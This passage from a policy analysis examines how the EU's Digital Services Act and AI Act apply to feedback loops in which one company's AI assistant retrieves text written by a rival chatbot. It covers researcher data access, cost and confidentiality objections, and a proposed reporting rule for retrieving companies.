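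Researchers must apply separately for each platform, according to Bruns's notes, so anyone studying how ChatGPT and another company's chatbot influence each other would need two approvals. If the other chatbot isn't designated, Article 40 gives no access to its half of the loop.

### An assistant that reads a rival's text

In the earlier example, a chatbot wrote a dishwasher guide for a retailer, and an assistant retrieves it. The assistant could be designated, like ChatGPT, while the chatbot could belong to a smaller rival that has not been designated.

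| Duty | Assistant that retrieves the guide | Rival chatbot that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent feedback loops (AI Act, Article 15(4)) | No | No |
| Monitor interaction with other AI systems (AI Act, Article 72(2)) | No | No |
| Assess systemic risks (DSA, Article 34) | Yes, but probably not for dishwashers | No |
| Give vetted researchers internal data (DSA, Article 40(4)) | Yes, for research on systemic risks | No |

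The AI Act's two duties don't apply here because recommending dishwashers isn't a high-risk use. If a software company built a hiring tool on the assistant's model and sold it under its own name, that company would be the provider and would have to meet both duties from December 2027. It would have to decide whether reading a web page counts as "interaction" with the chatbot that wrote it. Including such pages seems sensible, since their content can change the tool's output just as a direct message can. But the Act doesn't settle this, and the company may not know that a chatbot wrote the page.

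The subject of the page matters just as much under the DSA. A poor choice of dishwasher is very unlikely to count as a systemic risk, but if the rival's chatbot had written a page with the wrong election date, the assistant's provider would have a much stronger reason to assess how such pages reach its answers. The provider could still describe the problem as coming from outside its service. According to Scott and Jahangir, in its report X treated AI-generated intimate images mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere, although X has its own chatbot.

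The assistant's model could also repeat the rival's claim without searching, if it learned the claim during training. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, but Article 34 also covers "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function on that basis. If they are wrong, the assessment would cover the false date when it comes from a search, but might not when it comes from the model's training.

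Both companies may have separate duties for the underlying models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It's unclear whether these risks include a feedback loop that neither model would create alone.

### Arguments about wider duties

Roa Powell, Lena-Maria Böswald and Tyreese Calnan argue that EU and UK rules don't do enough about the risks that AI Overviews pose to news media, according to interface's *Lena-Maria Böswald in MLex*. Their concern is the future of news, so their argument is a more direct reason to monitor how AI answers affect publishers than to monitor loops between chatbots.

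Stravato Emes (2026) argues in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that even more platform data would show only what a system did, not how it affected people. In a loop that runs through people, an assistant's logs could contain every answer it gave without recording which answers people republished. Wider duties would therefore need to support research with users as well as access to logs.

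It is reasonable to object that this would be expensive, since providers would have to store what their assistants retrieved for millions of conversations and compare it with past answers. Regulators are also short of resources. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that most of the work on researchers' applications falls on Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their EU base. The two laws already overlap for companies like OpenAI, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says they "do not map neatly" onto each other, so a third set of duties could produce a lot of paperwork and little measurement.

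Companies also object on grounds of confidentiality. The law firm Matheson, in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, expects regulators to face difficult judgments about companies' confidentiality and data security concerns. Bruns's notes record platforms' claims that researchers would mishandle sensitive data, and the reply that the same platforms sell such data. The concern has some force for search assistants, because people's questions can reveal their health or finances. But many tests for feedback need only totals. A researcher checking whether other assistants had picked up a randomly chosen wording would need counts of each wording, not individual conversations.

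The hardest objection is that a loop between two companies may be neither company's responsibility. In the toy model at the start, halving either link halves the loop gain, so the arithmetic gives no reason to hold one company responsible rather than the other. Each company could also truthfully report that its own link was harmless without the other's.

It is practical to start with the company that retrieves the text, because it knows which pages it fetched, while the company whose chatbot wrote them usually doesn't know where they went. A modest rule would require the retrieving company to report how often its assistant retrieves pages that closely match the assistant's own earlier answers. The company could do this without a rival's cooperation and without revealing anyone's questions. This would detect the kind of loop in Druck and Smith's simulations, but it would miss loops in which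 a rival's system rewrites all the text before it comes back. Finding those would require a regulator that could get records from both companies.

The Commission is evaluating the DSA, including which services it covers. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that the Commission is accepting evidence until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish by November 2027, just before the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply.
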